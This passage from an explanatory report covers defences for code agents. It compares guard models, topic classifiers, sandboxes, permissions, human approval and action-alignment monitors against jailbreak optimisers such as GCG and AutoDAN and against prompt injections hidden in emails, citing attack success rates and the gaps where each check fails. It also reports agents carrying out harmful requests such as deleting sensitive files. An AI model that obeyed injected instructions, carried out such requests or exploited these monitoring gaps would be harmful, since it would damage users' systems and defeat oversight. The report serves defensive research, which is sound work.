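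### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model used to check whether a request or reply should be blocked. Guo and colleagues tested two such defences from Meta. LlamaFirewall is a framework that combines several checks, and Llama Guard 3 classifies text by the kind of harm it involves. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for OpenCodeInterpreter on the 810 RedCode-Exec requests.

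| Requests | No guard | LlamaFirewall | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.46 | 53.58 | 53.33 |
| GCG | 54.69 | 50.37 | 50.99 |
| AmpleGCG | 41.11 | 28.27 | 39.63 |
| AdvPrompter | 46.42 | 46.17 | 45.56 |
| AutoDAN | 29.26 | 28.52 | 28.52 |

LlamaFirewall prevented about 104 of AmpleGCG's 333 successes and 35 of GCG's 443, but only two of AdvPrompter's 376 and six of AutoDAN's 237. Like perplexity filters, it caught unreadable text more easily. The paper does not explain why it stopped so many more of AmpleGCG's successes than GCG's. Llama Guard 3 stopped only a small share of each method's successes and did not show the same pattern.

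LlamaFirewall reduced the number of successful plain requests by 15, from about 449, and Llama Guard 3 reduced it by 17. With either guard in place, plain requests still succeeded more often than requests from any of the four optimisers. Many RedCode-Exec requests look routine, so a guard may not detect anything harmful in their wording or subject.

A filter that recognises only attack text can, at best, reduce an optimiser's success rate to that of the same requests without the attack text. On RedCode-Exec, this agent already carried out more than half of the plain requests and none of the optimisers did better, so a filter had no gain to remove. The same filter could be much more useful when an agent refuses most plain requests. On RedCode-Gen, for example, blocking every suffix could remove GCG's gain of 26 percentage points against OpenCodeInterpreter. Guo and colleagues report guard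 results only for RedCode-Exec, where such a filter could help least.

They also give no false alarm rates for harmless coding requests, although a guard may need training for its task to keep these low. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* tested a general safety classifier on finding malicious instructions in emails. The classifier caught most of the attacks but also flagged many harmless emails, perhaps because these were spam and resembled the content it had learned to block. A guard's instructions can also matter. When Gemini checked its own input for attacks, its detection rate ranged from 22.8% to 81.6% across three descriptions of what to look for.

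Another approach is to screen requests by subject. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes classifiers that Anthropic uses with Claude Fable 5. They flag requests related to cybersecurity and several other topics, and the system either refuses those requests or passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This could catch a request for malware with or without a suffix. It will also flag legitimate security work, but passing a request to a weaker model inconveniences the user less than refusing it. According to the article, Anthropic acknowledges that these precautions are imperfect and may reduce performance when they should not. The classifiers would probably also miss some requests like those in RedCode-Exec, because deleting a file is not obviously a cybersecurity topic.

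### Limits on what an agent can do

Refusals don't fully determine how much damage an agent can do. Guo and colleagues sent the plain RedCode-Exec requests to MetaGPT, a framework in which several agents work together. It refused only 2.47% of them, carried out 24.98%, and tried and failed to carry out the rest. Guo and colleagues give no reason for these failures, and nothing suggests they were deliberate, but developers can make harmful actions fail on purpose.

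Running a code agent in a sandbox, as the code-agent studies do, can limit the damage from an attack. When an agent deleted a sensitive file in a RedCode-Exec test, the scoring script restored it from a backup. The study counted the deletion as a successful attack, but a company with the same sandbox and backup would have lost very little.

A sandbox protects the machine the agent runs on, so it does not stop a user from asking for malware and using it somewhere else. Of the 1,152 requests in the code-agent study, 342 asked for such malware. A sandbox can also leak data if it contains private files and has an open network connection.

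Limited permissions restrict which files, commands and connections an agent can use. In Guo and colleagues' tests, nearly three quarters of the plain Python requests involving sensitive files and directories succeeded. An agent without access to those files would presumably have failed at most of these tasks, however the request was worded. The researchers did not test this, but they found that OpenCodeInterpreter's list of blocked commands did not reliably prevent the harm it was meant to stop. Denying access to a file is probably more dependable than listing every command that could damage it.

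Human approval makes the agent wait for a person before it takes a risky step. Guo and colleagues assumed that no one would review the agent's actions, partly because an inattentive reviewer may approve a harmful one, but they did not measure how often this happens. More fundamentally, the user may be the attacker, and will approve the action they asked for. Approval is more useful when someone else, such as an administrator, gives it, or when the harmful instruction came from a document the user did not write.

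The strongest measured results for monitoring also come from attacks hidden in documents. Google's researchers tested a classifier that sees the user's request and the action the agent proposes, but not the email that may contain the attack. If a user asks for a summary and the agent tries to send a message, the classifier can block the message because it does not fit the request. With this classifier, three automated attacks on Gemini 2.0 succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, and at most 3% when the researchers optimised the attacks against it. With a perplexity filter instead, the corresponding rates reached 99.8% and 75.0%.

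The check works because the attacker and the user want different things. When the user is the attacker, as in the code-agent study, a harmful action fits the request, so the classifier has no basis for flagging it. A monitor for malicious users would instead need rules about which actions are unacceptable no matter who asks for them. Even against hidden instructions, the check can miss a harmful action that resembles what the user wanted, and the researchers did not study how often it blocks legitimate actions.

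Monitoring can also cover multiple requests. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days from business customers who use its most capable models, to help deal with malicious activity. These records could reveal repeated attempts that look harmless individually, though the article gives no evidence of how well this works.

### Results for current models

Recent models refuse malicious coding requests much more often than most of the agents in the 2025 study, but their results depend on the test. *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*, a news report on Claude Opus 4.5, says that the model refused all 150 malicious requests in an Anthropic coding test. The model did worse in another test in Claude Code, which included requests for malware and software to overwhelm websites with traffic. The requests and the surrounding software both differed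 between the tests, so either could explain the gap.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored between its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8 on safety tests for coding and computer use, so a newer model is not always safer than the one before it. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although that result covers harmful requests in general.

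Safety instructions in a system prompt can also improve how a model handles harmful requests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, handled these requests better on the company's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the developer interface without a system prompt. Mythos 5.1 showed a similar improvement with these instructions. Code agents usually have their own system prompts, so their developers cannot assume that the agents will behave like the chatbot.

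Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier than Sonnet 4.6, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting work. This change is hard to capture in a refusal rate because such a question neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

Filters for attack text are also more worthwhile when agents refuse often, because an optimiser then has more refusals to overcome. However, the four optimisers may not be able to overcome them. *RedEvoAgent* reports that three of the four often made newer agents refuse more.
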